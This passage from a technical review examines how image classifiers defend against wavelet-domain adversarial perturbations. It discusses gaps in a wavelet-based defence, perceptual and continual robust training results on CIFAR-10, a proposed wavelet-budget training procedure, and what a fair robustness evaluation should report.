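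These are sensible tests, but the theory behind the combination has a gap. The appendix proves that small pixel changes produce small detail coefficients, but the main text relies on the false converse that small detail coefficients imply small pixel changes. An even brightness shift has no details at any level. A pattern of uniform 8 by 8 squares aligned with the transform's grid has no details at the three levels that ASD examines, whatever its contrast. The attack with the detail penalty could move towards such patterns, but the paper reports results for only one penalty weight.

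Both parts of the defence can also miss sparse wavelet changes. The largest possible detail in one level 1 block has length 1. In an otherwise flat area, averaging over nine positions reduces it to 0.11, which is below the threshold. A change of 0.5 to one coefficient would therefore escape the mask, although it moves four pixels by 64/255, eight times the limit used to train the detector. This does not contradict ASD's results, because ASD was designed for patterns that cover large areas. However, it does mean that using wavelets in a defence does not make it robust to wavelet attacks in general.

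### Perceptual training and unforeseen attacks

A defender could also try to cover everything that looks similar to the original instead of listing attacks. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, does this by replacing the pixel norm with LPIPS, a learned distance between network features. Its perturbation set contains every change that keeps LPIPS below a limit. A wavelet perturbation that barely affects those features is in the set, even if it exceeds the usual pixel budgets. The protection is therefore limited by how well LPIPS measures similarity.

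Researchers test whether such robustness is general by using attacks that the model was not trained on. Kang and colleagues studied how robustness transfers between types of perturbation, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of varied attacks, including artificial snow and elastic distortion. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues use that benchmark's eight core attacks and four others in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They cite their own earlier benchmark to say that perceptual training and similar defences do not reach high robustness across attacks.

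Their CIFAR-10 results show that an average can be uninformative. The JPEG attack changes the DCT coefficients used by the JPEG format, and StAdv shifts parts of the image slightly.

| Attack | L2 training | L∞ training | L∞ training with noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| L2, 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| JPEG | 64.2% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
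| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% | 42.3% |
| Average of 12 attacks | 44.3% | 48.7% | 51.6% |
| Union of 12 attacks | 0.1% | 1.3% | 8.4% |

The JPEG attack is the closest of these to a wavelet attack, and both pixel-trained models kept more than half of their accuracy under it. The L2-trained model did better, which is consistent with an orthonormal DCT preserving L2 length. At this strength, changing transform coefficients reduced accuracy far less than shifting parts of the image did.

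The noise penalty in the last column discourages the class scores from moving when the program adds random noise to the image. Dai and colleagues also propose an adversarial version, which adds

λ × max over δ ∈ Δ of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂

to the training loss, where h(x) is the list of class scores. In their main L2 experiment, with λ = 1, this raised accuracy under the unfamiliar StAdv attack from 2.1% to 48.2%, at a cost of less than two points on clean images. They prove that the difference in loss between two attacks depends on how far each can move the scores. Training limits this movement only for the known attack, so the proof gives no guarantee against a new one.

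When a new attack appears, the defender can fine-tune the model on it, but the model may lose robustness to earlier attacks. Fine-tuning an L2-trained model on StAdv alone reduced its L2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, L2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

### Training on wavelet coefficients

A defender could put a wavelet budget directly into adversarial training. With a limit τ on the sum of absolute coefficient changes, the goal is

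min over θ of E[ max over ‖Wδ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the program would do the following:

1. Compute the pixel gradient and apply the wavelet transform to it.
2. Change the coefficients with the largest gradient entries. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack, SLIDE, does this with pixels, because changing only one value per step is too slow.
3. Soft-threshold the coefficient changes, with a threshold that brings their absolute sum down to τ. This gives the nearest perturbation within the budget.
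4. Invert the transform and clip the pixels to the range 0 to 1. Clipping can push the coefficients over budget again, so repeat steps 3 and 4 until both limits hold.
5. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, update the model on the perturbed images.

Whether this adds anything depends on τ. Ordinary L2 training with the usual limit of 0.5 already covers any τ up to 0.5. A larger τ would add large changes to a few coefficients. A limit for each subband, based on Watson's visibility thresholds, would instead add dense changes to fine diagonal detail. The defender could also keep the pixel balls and include the wavelet step as a fourth candidate in MSD.

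The Haar transform adds almost no computation because it needs only a few additions per value, while each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. The extra training time comes from adding another attack. Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, counted up to the best training epoch, give a rough guide. L2 training alone took 8.7 hours. Training on four attacks took 61.1 hours with the max strategy and 51.6 with avg, but only 13.2 with one attack chosen at random per batch. The random strategy had a union accuracy of 30.8%, compared with 37.4% for max.

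It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model on a wavelet budget and then measured its robustness to wavelet attacks. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* trains on altered wavelet coefficients, but to improve generalisation. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* found that training on low DCT frequencies protects against attacks at those frequencies, and the same could plausibly hold for wavelets. Kouni and colleagues suggest their Gabor ellipsoid as a testbed for such defences. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem gives a reason to expect some loss of robustness to dense pixel noise, but only an experiment could show how much.

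### What a fair test must report

A test should report the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the perturbations, measured after the images are clipped and rounded to valid pixel values. Some images can exceed a limit even when the average is within it, so the test should also report the maximum or the share of images within each limit. Readers can then tell which existing defences and certificates were supposed to cover the attack.

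The perturbation's energy in each subband is just as easy to compute, for both pixel and wavelet attacks. Random pixel noise already puts about 75% of its energy in the level 1 details, so that is the baseline. A claim that an attack favours fine detail, like the one behind *Trans-defense*, therefore needs evidence that the attack puts a larger share there.

Four runs on the same images would separate the effect of the coordinates from the effect of the perturbation set:

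| Search coordinates | Perturbation set | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Pixel ball | Baseline |
| Wavelets | Pixel ball | Effect of the coordinates alone |
| Pixels | Wavelet set | Effect of the set alone |
| Wavelets | Wavelet set | The complete wavelet attack |

The two runs in the pixel ball must apply the pixel limit at every step. Shirian and colleagues found that clipping a finished perturbation can make an attack fail when it could have succeeded within the limit. Clipping only at the end would therefore make the wavelet attack look far more dependent on leaving the pixel ball than it is.

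Matching attacks on one norm does not ensure that their perturbations are equally visible. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues matched the L1 size of perturbations made with and without a cap of 16/255 on each value, but the median L∞ norm was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it. It would be better to adjust each attack's strength until people detect the perturbations equally often, at a stated image size and viewing distance, and then compare success rates. Without human participants, researchers should report several scores and avoid calling the perturbations imperceptible.

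The attacker must know the defence and attack all of it, including any denoiser, mask or routing step. A defence against wavelet perturbations should be tested by running both pixel and wavelet searches through the complete system, with several random starts and at least one gradient-free attack. Maini and colleagues used ten restarts and found that attacks succeeded noticeably more often, especially gradient-free ones. The main result should be the union accuracy over all these runs, since a real attacker can choose a different method for each image.
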